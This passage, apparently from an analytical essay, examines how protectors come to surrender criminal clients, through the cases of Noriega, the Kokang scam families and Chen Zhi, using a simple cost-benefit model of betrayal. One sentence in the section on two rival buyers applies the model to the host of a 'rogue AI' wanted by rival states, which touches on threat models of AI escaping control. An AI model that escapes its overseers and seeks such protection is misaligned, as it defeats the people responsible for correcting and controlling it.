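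Spadafora's brother took the case to Congress, and in June 1986 Seymour Hersh described Noriega's drug dealing on the front page of the New York Times. A Panamanian diplomat told Eisner that he had shown Hersh an intelligence report and that, when the editors delayed the article, he offered the material to CBS and warned the Times that it was about to lose its scoop.

The protection continued even after this. Officials from the CIA and the State and Defense Departments reviewed the policy that summer and, according to McNeil, chose to "put Noriega on the shelf until Nicaragua was settled". Elliott Abrams, the State Department official in charge of Latin America, denied that Nicaragua was the reason for the delay.

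Noriega then lost the officials who had most use for him. In November 1986 the public learned that White House staff had secretly sold arms to Iran and spent some of the proceeds on the Contras. North and Poindexter lost their posts over the Iran–Contra affair, and Casey died the following May.

Noriega was losing support at home as well. In June 1987 his former deputy, Colonel Roberto Díaz Herrera, accused him of rigging the 1984 election and killing Spadafora, and thousands marched to demand his resignation. Marshall argues that Noriega's help to the DEA made this worse. Operation Pisces had frightened depositors into withdrawing between $2 billion and $4 billion from Panama's banks, and business leaders angry about the damage organised many of the protests. In July the United States suspended military and economic aid.

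On 4 February 1988, grand juries in Miami and Tampa indicted Noriega. The Miami charges covered cocaine and the Medellín traffickers, and the Tampa charges concerned more than 1.4 million pounds of marijuana, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panama's Leader Noriega Indicted in 2 Drug Cases*. Less than eight weeks earlier, Lawn had told Admiral Murphy that there was too little evidence for an indictment. Noriega had been useful to the DEA and the CIA for years, but he had done nothing for the federal prosecutors in Florida, who could charge him without either agency turning against him.

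### Sanctions, an exit offer and the invasion

Three weeks later Panama's president, Eric Arturo Delvalle, tried to dismiss Noriega on television. The army stood by Noriega, and Delvalle went into hiding. The Reagan administration froze Panamanian assets and withheld the $6.5 million a month it paid for use of the canal. Panama uses US dollars, which it cannot print, so by the middle of March the government could not pay thousands of its employees.

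Two State Department officials then offered Noriega asylum in Spain and said the United States would not ask for his extradition or try to seize his money abroad. In return, he had to promise to retire his closest accomplices and every officer with more than 25 years of service. The talks failed because he insisted on staying in Panama. An earlier plan for his retirement had also collapsed. The New York Review of Books suggests this may have been because his officers feared he would abandon them, or because he feared the Medellín traffickers would kill him once he had no army.

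Noriega had also grown used to hearing milder messages from some US officials than from others. In 1987 Murphy visited him twice to suggest reforms. Murphy said he went as a private businessman, but Blandón said Noriega took the visits as a message from the US government that he could stay in power until February 1989.

In May 1989 Noriega annulled an election that his opponents were winning. In October some of his own soldiers tried to overthrow him. The new administration of George H. W. Bush, caught by surprise, was slow to help, and the coup failed. According to Roos, the criticism that followed pushed Bush towards a large military operation. On 16 December Panamanian soldiers killed an off-duty US Marine at a roadblock, and four days later about 24,000 US troops invaded. The fighting killed 23 US servicemen, about 300 Panamanian soldiers and at least 200 civilians, according to the Los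 Angeles Times' *Noriega Found Guilty of Eight Drug, Racketeering Charges* (1992). Other estimates of the civilian dead range from 500 to several thousand.

Noriega escaped the first attack, and the US government offered $1 million for help in catching him. On 24 December he took refuge in the Vatican's embassy. US troops surrounded the building and played rock music at it through loudspeakers, which made his hosts want him gone. The papal envoy, José Sebastián Laboa, pressed him to leave but would not hand him over, and on 3 January 1990 Noriega walked out and surrendered. His protection there rested on diplomatic law and the Church's tradition of asylum, not on payment.

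### The paid witness

The Miami jury convicted Noriega on eight of ten counts in April 1992 and acquitted him on the other two, which concerned a cocaine shipment by yacht. The judge sentenced him to 40 years. Three years later prosecutors disclosed that the Cali cartel might have paid one of their witnesses.

Ricardo Bilonick was a former Panamanian diplomat and associate of Noriega whose cargo airline had carried about 20 tons of Medellín cocaine to Miami. Prosecutors could not persuade him to surrender, so they made a deal with Luis Santacruz, a Cali smuggler serving 23 years in the United States. They agreed to help shorten Santacruz's sentence if he could bring Bilonick in. Bilonick surrendered and testified, and Santacruz's sentence was cut by nine years. The prosecutors never told Noriega's lawyers about the arrangement, according to The Seattle Times' *Informant Told Noriega Prosecutors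 Cali Drug Cartel Paid Their Witness* (1995).

Rempel's *Cartel Drug Bosses Helped U.S Convict Noriega* reports how Cali secured its side of the bargain, as told by Jorge Salcedo, the cartel's former security chief. Bilonick asked for $2 million and settled for $1.25 million. Salcedo gave him $250,000 in a briefcase before he surrendered. The other $1 million was a certificate of deposit in a bank vault that needed two keys, one held by Bilonick's wife and the other by Salcedo, so neither side could take the money alone. Salcedo would bring his key only if the cartel's leaders liked the testimony. They did, and he delivered the million. The two keys partly replaced a judge who could enforce the deal, but Bilonick still had to trust Salcedo to come back.

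Bilonick called the allegation "idiotic". Kravitch treated the payment as disputed, but wrote that the government had come close to wilful blindness, because a prosecutor who had heard that Cali was offering to protect Bilonick's family chose not to ask whether the offer included money. Kravitch still refused a new trial, because Bilonick was one of more than forty prosecution witnesses and mainly confirmed what others had said. Rempel writes that the cartel acted to free Santacruz, the brother of one of its leaders, while Marshall thinks it wanted revenge for the trouble Noriega had caused it in Panama. Cali's money helped to convict Noriega only after the United States had dropped him, so it can't explain why he lost his protection.

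### Outbid or a liability

If anyone offered the United States more than Noriega did, it was most likely his Panamanian opponents. By early 1988 exiles, lawyers and a public relations firm were running something close to a shadow government in Washington, and they could offer the United States a friendly civilian administration in place of an embarrassing general. The Bush administration swore in such a government as the invasion began. Marshall points out that several of its members had sat on the board of First Interamericas, the Cali bank that Noriega closed. Noriega's services were also worth less to the United States after Iran–Contra.

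The timing counts against this reading. The opposition had as much to offer in 1984, when it had probably won an election that the army stole. The US embassy recommended breaking with Noriega that year and again in 1985, but the Reagan administration refused both times.

The political risk of keeping him changed far more. In April 1988, a New York Times/CBS poll found that 63% of Americans thought stopping drug trafficking by Central American leaders was more important than supporting those leaders for being anti-communist. After the indictments, any official who defended Noriega was defending an accused cocaine trafficker during a national panic about crack. The historian Michael Grow told Roos that the bad press had made it impossible to justify keeping him as an ally.

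The exit offer also suggests that Noriega had become a liability. The US government would hardly have offered to let him live in Spain, keep his money and avoid extradition if it had wanted to capture him. It seems to have wanted mainly to end its association with him, and it invaded only after he had refused to leave and had survived both sanctions and a coup attempt. Some officials still found him useful well after the indictments. In March 1989 the DEA relied on his forces to make arrests in a $433 million money-laundering case, and one of the main suspects escaped after a tip-off.

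## The Kokang crime families handed to China

Noriega's main protector was also the state that seized him, but the crime families in Kokang were protected by one country and wanted by another. Myanmar's army had sheltered them there since 2009, and China wanted them because they were robbing and imprisoning Chinese citizens. The army handed over several of the family heads in January 2024, less than four weeks after losing their district to rebels.

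### The bargain of 2009

Kokang is slightly smaller than Rhode Island and juts into China's Yunnan province. Until 2009, an ethnic armed group called the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA) controlled it under a ceasefire with Myanmar's government. The ruling generals ordered such groups to become Border Guard Forces, militias partly under army command. The MNDAA refused, and the army drove it out in an operation commanded by Min Aung Hlaing, who later led the 2021 coup.

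Bai Suocheng, the MNDAA's deputy commander, changed sides after the battle and brought four clans with him. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) lists them as the Bai, Wei, Liu and Li clans. *The Fall of the Kokang Cyber Scam Families in Northern Myanmar* (Tan, 2024) counts two Liu families and leaves out the Lis. The families' protection began when they betrayed their own commander, and the MNDAA wanted its territory back for the next 14 years.

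The army gave the families the right to rule Kokang. They ran its administration, police and militia, and could engage in any business they liked. The army had justified its attack as a blow against drug trafficking, but it then let the new rulers traffic drugs. Wei Huairen, a senior commander of the Kokang Border Guard Force, later told Chinese investigators that the army had provided weapons and money, according to Radio Free Asia's Burmese service. His elder brother sat in the national parliament. The family also drew government salaries for guarding the border, according to *Documentary exposes Wei family's northern Myanmar telecom fraud crimes* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarizes a police documentary. Outside Kokang, Liu Zhengxiang's company, Fully Light, acquired two jade mines, a coal mine and a monopoly on the border sugar trade.

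In return, the families held a stretch of the Chinese border that no central government had ever controlled directly. After the coup, their police helped suppress resistance, their politicians campaigned for the army's party, and the families negotiated with officials in Yunnan to reopen border trade. They also gave money. Liu donated about $1 million to conservative Buddhist foundations for the kind of monuments the generals like to be associated with. In December 2021, Min Aung Hlaing gave him one of the country's highest honours.

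The families were also protectors. Their casinos had long served Chinese gamblers, and from 2017 the online casinos began to turn into fraud operations, whose workers befriend strangers on the internet and talk them into fake investments. During the pandemic the operators began using forced labour on a large scale. The Record's *Crime bosses behind Myanmar cyber ‘fraud dens’ handed over to Chinese government* (2024) gives an estimate by Jason Tower, who headed USIP's Myanmar programme, that the clans controlled more than 200 compounds holding over 20,000 people. The Border Guard Force ran some of the compounds itself and took a share of the profits from others. A scam boss who paid the Wei family for armed guards therefore relied on a second bargain, between the family and the army, in which he had no say.

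### China asks, and then stops asking

Chinese officials had tolerated the families for years. Local officials in Yunnan worked with them on trade and the response to Covid, and in 2022 USIP asked whether Beijing was ignoring their crimes because the families were useful to its plans for Myanmar.

By 2023 the scams had become a political problem inside China. In May the foreign minister, Qin Gang, urged Min Aung Hlaing to act against them. According to a December 2023 USIP analysis, China spent more than half the year pleading with the junta and had received no response by September. On 5 September a deputy minister told Myanmar's police chief that China was starting a major crackdown and expected help.

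China says it also warned the families directly. In the documentary, which the Ministry of Public Security co-produced and state television broadcast in October 2026, Chinese working groups meet the families' representatives three times and achieve little. Global Times' *10-minute operation highlights China's decisive crackdown on northern Myanmar telecom fraud* (2026) quotes the film's interview with Bai Suocheng's son, Bai Yingcang, recorded before the son's execution: "We only realized in September 2023 that China was really taking action." Chinese officials had come to the border that month and told the families to end the fraud unconditionally.

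The story is plausible, although a condemned man speaking in a police film is a poor witness and the ministry has an interest in showing that it was patient. The families had done business with Chinese officials for more than a decade, and nothing in that experience would have given them reason to take a warning seriously.

On 1 October China invited prominent Kokang business figures to a trade fair in Yunnan and arrested them. Radio Free Asia's *China issues warrants for 10 people in Myanmar’s Kokang region* (2023) gives the number as 11. This was probably the ten-minute operation from the Global Times headline, in which China caught Wei Qingtao and Liu Zhengqi, members of two of the leading families. The men crossed the border because they still thought they were welcome, not because anyone had given them up.

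### The shootings and the offensive

Meanwhile, guards in Kokang were killing Chinese citizens who tried to leave. On 5 August 2023, armed men shot at more than 20 people fleeing a compound, killing six and injuring eight. Chinese police blamed a businessman who had obtained 30 workers from a company linked to the Bai family, according to Global Times' *20-plus Chinese nationals fleeing Myanmar scam compound shot at close range* (2026).

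In the notorious shooting of 20 October, guards at Crouching Tiger Villa fired on a crowd of workers who were trying to escape, and several Chinese citizens died. The compound belonged to Ming Xuechang, whose family worked for one of the four great families. A former editor of Global Times passed on a claim that four of the dead were undercover Chinese police officers, but The Irrawaddy could not verify it (*China Sentences 16 Kokang Crime Syndicate Members to Death*, 2025).

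A week later, on 27 October, the MNDAA and two allied ethnic armies, together called the Three Brotherhood Alliance, attacked the junta's forces across northern Shan State, which includes Kokang. They named the offensive Operation 1027, after the date, and promised to defeat the military dictatorship and eliminate the scam syndicates. Crisis Group's *Scam Centres and Ceasefires* (2024) says the second promise was "almost certainly" meant to win Beijing's favour. The alliance was reportedly planning the attack as early as June, so the deaths at Crouching Tiger Villa did not cause it, though they may have made China more willing to tolerate a war on its border.

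Many compound owners shut down or moved out as the rebels advanced. Within three weeks, more than 7,000 people had escaped from the compounds to China.

### The Ming warrants

China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, flew to Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, on 31 October. By early November he had a promise from Min Aung Hlaing to deal with the scams before the end of the year. On 12 November China issued warrants for Ming Xuechang and three of his relatives. In a move USIP calls unprecedented, the army sent a large force to find them, and within four days Myanmar had handed over the three relatives.

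Ming himself was dead. The junta reported that he shot himself during his arrest and died while receiving treatment. Radio Free Asia reported that he shot himself after the police had taken him into custody. The MNDAA says the army executed him.

Neither side is reliable here. The MNDAA was at war with the army and had reason to portray it as murderous. The army would have benefited from Ming's silence. He was 69, had represented its party in the state parliament, and presumably knew which officers had profited from Kokang. Such knowledge normally helps to keep a client safe, but once the protector has to give him up anyway, it becomes a reason to kill him before the handover. No independent account of the arrest has settled the matter.

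There is also some doubt about whether Ming's daughter, Ming Julan, was handed over. Early reports said she was, but The Irrawaddy points out that her name was missing from a later junta announcement and from the list of people a Chinese court sentenced to death in 2025.

The army was a reluctant partner. In mid-November it organised a crowd to march on the Chinese embassy in Yangon and denounce China's support for the rebels. It soon dropped this approach and began asking China for help.

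### Ten more warrants and the fall of Laukkaing

By December the MNDAA had taken most of Kokang and surrounded its main town, Laukkaing. China brought the two sides together in Kunming, the capital of Yunnan, on 7 and 8 December, and the MNDAA agreed not to attack the town for the time being.

On 10 December Chinese police issued warrants for ten more people and offered rewards. The list included Bai Suocheng and Bai Yingcang, and nine of the ten belonged to the Bai, Wei and Liu families. Most were current or former Kokang officials. The army could manage without the Mings, but it needed these people to hold the district. USIP's analysis, published that month, concluded that handing them over would amount to surrendering Kokang to the MNDAA.

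The army did not hand them over at once. A second round of talks on 23 December broke down, and about a week later the MNDAA attacked an army base north of Laukkaing. On 4 January 2024 the army left its last base in the town under a negotiated withdrawal, evacuating almost 2,400 soldiers and family members. Crisis Group calls it the most significant surrender in the Myanmar military's history. Courts martial reportedly sentenced three of the senior officers involved to death and three others to life imprisonment. China brokered a ceasefire on 11 January.

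On 30 January the junta handed ten suspects to Chinese police at Naypyidaw airport, and a charter flight took them to Kunming. Bai Suocheng came down the steps in handcuffs and a blue prison vest. Liu Zhengxiang, whom Min Aung Hlaing had decorated 25 months earlier, was also on the flight.

### Who gave up whom

By Tan's count, six of the ten people on the plane were on the December list: Bai Suocheng, Bai Yingcang, Wei Huairen, Liu Zhengxiang, Liu Zhengmao and Xu Laofa. The other four on the list, Bai Yinglan, Wei Rong, Wei Qingsong and Liu Jiguang, were still at large. Crisis Group mistakenly treats the two groups as the same. The Record has a different list, which includes Bai Suocheng's daughter and names Wei Chaoren in place of his brother, Wei Huairen. Tan's version is more likely to be right about the Weis, since a Chinese court later sentenced Wei Huairen.

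The rebel alliance alleged that the junta was still protecting the four missing people, according to BNI's *Junta Hands Over Some Kokang Telecom Scam Leaders with Chinese Warrants*. The alliance had an obvious motive for saying so, but the army could plausibly have kept back a few favoured clients. In October 2026 Chinese courts said they were handling Wei Rong and Wei Qingsong in separate cases, which may mean China has since caught them.

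The army gave up its own militia leaders, but most of the other suspects China received were much less important, and they came from several protectors. Crisis Group reports that the junta, its allied militias and various ethnic armed groups together handed over 41,000 people in 2023. The great majority were low-level scammers or trafficking victims. OCCRP's *Myanmar Hands Over 31,000 Telecom Scammers to China* (2023) reports that only 63 of the 31,000 people handed over by November 2023 were financiers or ringleaders, or about one in 500.

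The United Wa State Army, the strongest ethnic armed group on the border, began delivering people before the junta did. It has at least 25,000 fighters and close ties to China. On 5 and 6 September 2023 it handed over 1,207 Chinese citizens at a border bridge, its liaison officer told the news outlet Mizzima. Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar’s United Wa State Army deports alleged Chinese scammers* reports that Chinese police had helped with the raids. BNI's *UWSA Hands Over 762 Scammers to Chinese Police* (2024) reports that the army delivered another 762 in November 2024, although it had previously protected the scammers.

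The Wa leaders were slower to hand over their own people. When China issued warrants for two senior Wa officials, Bao Yanban and He Chuntian, the leaders at first only dismissed them from their posts, according to Frontier Myanmar's *UWSA fires top officials wanted by China for online scams*. Both men appear in the 2026 documentary, which recounts that Bao used to spread his cash on the roof and in the yard to stop it going mouldy.

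Noriega had likewise given up the workers at Darién and gone on sheltering their bosses. A protector loses very little by handing over workers, because the bosses can recruit or buy more. The state that receives them can also announce large numbers. China accepted tens of thousands of these workers but kept asking for the families.

### The race to deliver the families

USIP's December 2023 analysis suggests that, besides China's anger, the army feared that the MNDAA might capture the family heads first and hand them over itself. That would have given China proof that the rebels could police the border better than the army could, and more reason to work with them.

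If this is right, it is a slightly unusual example of pre-emptive betrayal, because the army was competing with the MNDAA, the families' oldest enemy, rather than with another of their protectors. Bai Suocheng had deserted the MNDAA in 2009. The army could not be sure that the MNDAA would hold back, as it might have been with a partner. The reward was also hard to share, since China's gratitude would go mainly to whoever put Bai Suocheng on the plane.

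The argument is an inference from the army's position, and USIP cites no officer who admitted to the fear. The fear could explain why the army wanted the families out of Laukkaing before the town fell, but it does not explain the handover very well. By 30 January the men were in Naypyidaw, far from any territory the MNDAA held, and the army could have kept them if it had still wanted to.

### Chinese pressure or battlefield defeat

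Requests alone got China almost nothing from the junta, but the junta could ignore them without penalty, so their failure is little evidence of how it would respond to pressure. The first heavy penalty was the rebel offensive, Operation 1027, which Crisis Group judges would not have been feasible without Beijing's acquiescence. China had known the MNDAA's leaders for decades and must have learned of the plan months in advance, yet did nothing to stop it. After the attack, Chinese diplomats mostly told the junta to show restraint and hand over suspects. They pushed both sides towards a ceasefire only when the rebels had taken most of what they wanted. The army's defeat was therefore partly a result of Chinese pressure, so the two should not be weighed against each other as if they were independent.

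The army acted on the Ming warrants within four days, while it still held Laukkaing, so pressure was enough to make it give up a minor family. It took 51 days to act on the December list, and lost Kokang in the meantime. It seems to have kept the great families, its most useful clients, until they stopped being useful. They had mainly supplied control of the district, so the value of their future services (the f in the inequality) fell to almost nothing on 4 January. Their militia had also been beaten, which left them with little means of revenge.

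The delay may have a more innocent explanation. Laukkaing was under siege for much of that time, and the army may have had trouble getting the men out.

Defeat can explain why the army no longer needed the families, but the army could still have let them retire quietly or slip away to Thailand. It sent them to China because the junta needed Chinese trade, investment and protection at the UN Security Council, and because only China could persuade the northern armed groups to stop fighting. Crisis Group's sources in Chinese institutions close to the government thought the regime could not risk alienating Beijing too far, however much it resented what had happened.

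The Wa army was under the same Chinese pressure and had lost no battle when it handed over more than a thousand people, seven weeks before the offensive began. So pressure could work without a defeat, at least on a group that depended heavily on China and was giving up people it could replace. The handover of the Kokang family heads probably required the defeat as well as the pressure.

### The trials

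On 29 September 2025 a court in Wenzhou, in eastern China, sentenced 39 members of the Ming syndicate, eleven of them to death, five to death with a two-year reprieve, and eleven to life imprisonment. The court put the proceeds of their gambling and fraud at more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion). China executed 11 people in the case on 29 January 2026. They included Wu Hongming, a fraud boss who had worked with the family, according to JURIST's *China executes 11 gang members linked to Myanmar scam compounds*.

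In February 2026 a court in Shenzhen executed Bai Yingcang and three other leading members of the Bai group. The Liu case was still before the courts that May.

Two courts in Fujian province issued first-instance verdicts in the Wei case on 13 October 2026, six days after the documentary finished its run. They sentenced Wei Huairen, his nephew Chen Dawei and a third defendant to death, and three others to life imprisonment, including Wei Qingtao, who had been arrested in October 2023. Another 55 defendants received sentences ranging from three years and three months to 24 years, according to Xinhua's *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death* (2026).

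*Chinese courts sentence three Myanmar-based Wei family crime group members to death* (Shen, 2026) reports the courts' finding that, from 2019, two groups within the Wei family set up compounds in Laukkaing and used their armed men to protect the crime bosses who moved in. The groups committed some frauds themselves and others jointly with these tenants. Their gambling and fraud involved more than 12.2 billion yuan. The courts also found that they helped fraud gangs kill workers who disobeyed, and that two Chinese citizens died as a result.

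Many of their customers and employees also went to prison. By the end of 2025, Chinese courts had sentenced more than 41,000 people returned from northern Myanmar. The sentences probably matter to other protectors and clients in the region, since a militia leader thinking of visiting China or trusting the junta now knows that being handed over can lead to execution.

### Where the scams went

In December 2023, before the trials, USIP reported that hundreds of the syndicates' leaders had fled Kokang, many of them to Karen State, on Myanmar's border with Thailand. There they found new protectors. Some expanded a compound called Taichang Park, 23 miles from the border town of Myawaddy, in partnership with the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, a militia allied with the junta. Others joined compounds under the Karen Border Guard Force, which had made much the same bargain with the army as the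 Kokang families. By early 2024, Tower told The Record, construction at Taichang was "booming".

The Karen compounds also shifted away from Chinese victims. They began to traffic workers from other countries and to aim their frauds at foreigners, especially Americans. This made sense if the operators had understood why the Kokang families fell. China had gone after the families because they preyed on Chinese citizens, and it did much less about the drug trade in the same border areas. A protector whose tenants defraud Americans has less to fear from China, and the United States has far less influence over a militia in Karen State than China has over one in Kokang.

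China could still reach them after the move. *Major three-part documentary chronicles China's efforts on combating Myanmar telecom fraud* (Deng, 2026) describes later joint operations against the compounds around Myawaddy, and in February 2025 China flew home a first group of 200 suspects from Myanmar by way of Thailand. Registered telecom fraud cases in China fell by 15.6% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Part of that fall may be because some frauds now target victims in other countries, whom Chinese police do not count.

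USIP had also expected the handovers to damage the army's relations with its other militias, because they could see what had happened to Bai Suocheng. But any damage was limited, and in September 2025 three Karen armed groups agreed to provide security for the junta's election.

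## Chen Zhi in Cambodia, wanted by both the United States and China

A scam boss who switched from Chinese to American victims could end up wanted by both countries, as Chen Zhi did. He was the Chinese-born chairman of the Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged him with fraud and claimed about $15 billion in bitcoin as its proceeds. Cambodia, which had sheltered him for years, arrested him twelve weeks later and sent him to China.

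The Prince Group denies that it or Chen did anything unlawful. In November 2025 it said it "categorically rejects" the accusations and complained of the "unlawful seizure" of billions of dollars in assets, according to The Record's *Alleged cyber scam kingpin arrested, extradited to China*. Chen's lawyer did not respond to a request for comment for The New York Times' *Why Cambodia Handed Over a Man Accused of Stealing Billions in Crypto Scam* (2026).

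### An adviser to two prime ministers

According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026), a research group based in Geneva, Chen apparently fled to Cambodia in 2009 to escape the Chinese police. He became a Cambodian citizen in 2014, which required an investment of more than $250,000. In 2020 he received the title *neak oknha*, or "prominent tycoon", which required a donation of $500,000. That same year he became an adviser to the prime minister, Hun Sen, with the rank of a minister, after giving the government more than $18 million. He later advised Hun Sen's son and successor, Hun Manet.

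Asia Sentinel's *Chen Zhi Extradition Removes a Thorn in Beijing’s Flesh* adds that Chen was close to Sar Kheng, a former interior minister, and to his son Sar Sokha, who took over the ministry and had once shared a company with Chen.

These ties show that Chen had access to powerful people, but not that he paid them to keep the police away. That claim comes from the US indictment, which alleges that he and his executives bribed officials and used political influence in several countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*.

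China was allegedly one of those countries. Beijing's police set up a task force on the Prince Group in May 2020, and Chinese courts heard at least 13 criminal cases involving the group over the next five years, but Chen stayed free. The indictment says one of his associates was in touch with officials at China's Ministry of Public Security, and that one of these officials promised in May 2023 to get Prince Group associates "off the hook". If this is true, Chen had protectors inside one of the states that wanted him.

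### The American case

Prosecutors in Brooklyn filed the indictment on 8 October 2025 and unsealed it on 14 October, according to The Hill's *US indicts ‘mastermind’ of Cambodian cyberscam network, seizes $15B in Bitcoin*. They accused Chen of running compounds where trafficked workers were forced to defraud strangers online. They also alleged that he kept ledgers of each compound's profits and discussed beating workers who "caused trouble", but said they should not be "beaten to death".

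The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Chen and the Prince Group on 14 October (*U.S. and U.K. authorities jointly target a network based in Southeast Asia*, a 2025 note by the law firm Willkie). The American list had 146 targets (US Treasury, *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*).

On the same day, the Justice Department filed a civil forfeiture complaint, a lawsuit against property instead of a person, for 127,271 bitcoin. It was the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. The government already held the coins and asked a court for ownership of them.

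Britain seized dozens of Chen's properties in London, including a £100 million office building. Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea also took measures against him, including asset seizures, sanctions and travel bans. Cambodia's government said only that it hoped the countries imposing sanctions had "sufficient proof".

### The handover

In December 2025 a royal decree revoked Chen's Cambodian citizenship, according to Caixin's *The Downfall of the Cyber Kingpin Behind the $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure* (2026). The foreign ministry later cited a 5 September amendment to the nationality law, which predated the US charges. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia finalizes process to arbitrarily strip citizenship* (2026) says the new procedure requires no criminal conviction. A committee led by the interior minister recommends the revocation, and the prime minister requests the decree.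 If officials followed this procedure with Chen, the interior minister who led the committee was Sar Sokha, his old business partner.

Cambodian police arrested Chen and two other men on 6 January 2026. The interior ministry called all three "Chinese nationals" and said the operation followed a Chinese request and several months of joint investigation, according to *Founder and Chairman of Prince Group Arrested* by the state news agency AKP. Some reports also date Chen's transfer to 6 January, but Chinese state television footage shows a police team escorting him from Phnom Penh on 7 January, according to Global Times' *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed after ringleader and key members* (2026).

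On 8 January Cambodia's central bank ordered the liquidation of Prince Bank, which Chen had founded. Thousands of workers left scam compounds around the country that month. The police were mostly absent, and some Prince-linked compounds were reportedly moving staff and equipment to new sites.

Cambodia sent two more of the group's leading members to China, Li Xiong on 1 April and Liu Ren on 17 June. A week later the United States sanctioned another nine people and 26 entities, according to Global Sanctions' *US adds 35 linked to cyber scam network to transnational criminal organisation* (2026).

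Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Caixin report that prosecutors had dropped an earlier count of concealing criminal proceeds and added copyright infringement and intentional injury. The injury charge can carry the death penalty, whereas the American charges carried at most 40 years in prison.

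Cambodia has also continued to dismantle the business. In October 2026 the Cambodian news site CEN reported that a court had frozen nearly $1 billion in assets in connection with the case and that the authorities had detained six suspected ringleaders. The following month the government revoked 18 casino licences linked to the group, according to The Star's *Cambodia revokes 18 Prince-linked casino licences as scam crackdown rolls on* (2026).

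### Why Cambodia acted when it did

Hun Manet says his government acted once it learned of the alleged crimes. "We did not know that he was the kingpin," he told AFP in February (The Star, *Scam centres 'destroying' Cambodia's economy, PM tells AFP*, 2026). He may not have known everything, but the US charges had been public since October, and Chinese courts had been convicting people in Prince Group cases for years.

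China's request is the best-supported explanation for the handover, because both governments acknowledge it. Cambodia also had good reason to comply, since China is its largest foreign investor and main arms supplier. But Beijing's police had been investigating the Prince Group for more than five years, so China's interest in Chen doesn't explain why Cambodia gave him up that winter.

The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime thinks the Western action changed China's behaviour. Once other countries were seizing Chen's assets and might put him on trial, China had more reason to get him first. On this view, the United States helped bring about his handover to China. The order of events fits this account, but what Chinese officials said to Cambodia in private is not public.

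Sanctions may also have put direct pressure on Cambodia. A bill in the US Congress named several senior Cambodian officials as complicit in the scams, so the people protecting Chen could expect penalties of their own. A Thai academic's analysis, reported in The Nation's *Chen Zhi’s reported arrest could reshape Cambodia’s political landscape* (2026), links the American pressure to Chen's alleged financial ties to Cuba's state cigar company, which let Washington portray Cambodia as a money-laundering hub for America's adversaries. Samady Ou, a Cambodian activist writing in Asia Times, notes that the government ignored Western demands for months. This suggests that sanctions alone were not enough, though they could still have added to the pressure from China.

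Thailand and Cambodia were also fighting over their border, and in December 2025 the Thai military began airstrikes on scam compounds in Cambodia. Sheltering the industry now carried a risk of military attack, and the conflict increased Cambodia's need for its main arms supplier, China. The decree on Chen's citizenship came the same month. The conflict may have contributed to Cambodia's decision to give him up, but this is an inference from dates and motives, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the Chinese request.

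Ou gives more weight to events in Venezuela, where US forces had seized President Nicolás Maduro a few days before Chen's arrest. Cambodia's leaders may well have worried that the Americans would come for Chen too. But they had already revoked Chen's citizenship in December, and the investigation with China had been under way for months, so Maduro's capture can at most have sped up their decision.

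### What the seizures did to Chen's protection

Seizing a client's money lowers the fee f in the protector's inequality, because the client has less to pay with. It also lowers d, because a protector who sees a client losing his fortune will expect fewer payments in later years. A buyer can do this without having any influence over the protector or offering it anything. The United States had no extradition treaty with Cambodia, but it could still seize Chen's bitcoin.

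The effect on Chen's own position is less clear. The bitcoin was worth more than 800 times the $18 million he had reportedly given the government by 2020, so he could have lost most of his fortune and still kept paying. The assets frozen in October 2026 would have covered the same donations about 50 times over. The Justice Department's announcement did not explain when or how the department obtained the coins, and Chen may have lost the use of them well before October 2025.

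The sanctions probably did more damage to his future income. Foreign banks and business partners had strong reasons to avoid the Prince Group, and Chen was less useful to Cambodia as an investor once other governments treated his money as stolen.

Much of his remaining wealth was also inside Cambodia, where the government could take control of it whether or not he was still protected. The government closed his bank within two days of arresting him, and a regulator suspended sales of his housing projects. Cambodia may have preferred to deal with these assets itself before foreign governments made further claims on them, though a frozen asset does not necessarily end up with the state that froze it.

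Cambodia could also give up one client without losing the rest of its scam industry. The industry earns an estimated $12.5 billion a year, equal to between 30% and 50% of the country's formal GDP. Hun Manet says most of this does not reach the government. Three weeks after Chen's arrest, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reported that many other well-known bosses were still operating alongside the politicians who protected them. No official who had taken the Prince Group's donations or openly worked with it had faced justice.

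### Choosing between two buyers

When two states want the same client, the protector has to consider what each will do with him as well as what each will pay. Selling to buyer 1 is worth

R₁ − L₁ − P₂

where R₁ and L₁ are the reward and the cost of betrayal, as before, and P₂ is the penalty the disappointed buyer imposes.

In an invented example, the United States offers a protector 40 for a client, China offers 20, and whichever state loses will impose a penalty of 5. Exposure from an American trial would harm the protector by 35, and exposure from a Chinese trial by only 5. Handing the client to the United States is therefore worth 40 − 35 − 5 = 0, and handing the client to China is worth 20 − 5 − 5 = 10. The protector chooses China even though it offers half as much, and the United States would have to offer more than 50 to win. A rogue AI's host would face the same problem if rival states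 both wanted the AI.

Several observers think Cambodia made a choice like this. Jacob Sims, a visiting fellow at Harvard who studies transnational crime, told The Record that sending Chen to China was "the best among bad options" for Cambodia and would keep "broader elite complicity" out of an American courtroom. The Cambodia Daily's *Watchdogs question Chen Zhi extradition* reports that the Cambodia Advocacy Team, a group based in Australia, argues that Cambodia skipped its own courts to avoid scrutiny of Chen's links to Hun Sen and Hun Manet.

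American trials tend to expose a defendant's dealings with his protectors. Noriega's case put US payments to him on the public record. A US prosecutor could offer Chen a shorter sentence in return for testimony, and officials in Phnom Penh are among the people he could most usefully testify against.

China had its own reasons to keep Chen out of a US court. Jason Tower, now at the Global Initiative, told The New York Times that Chen in US custody was "the last thing the Chinese want". A trial in New York could have examined the alleged dealings with the security ministry. If China tries him, it can control much more of what the public hears, which would suit both China and Cambodia.

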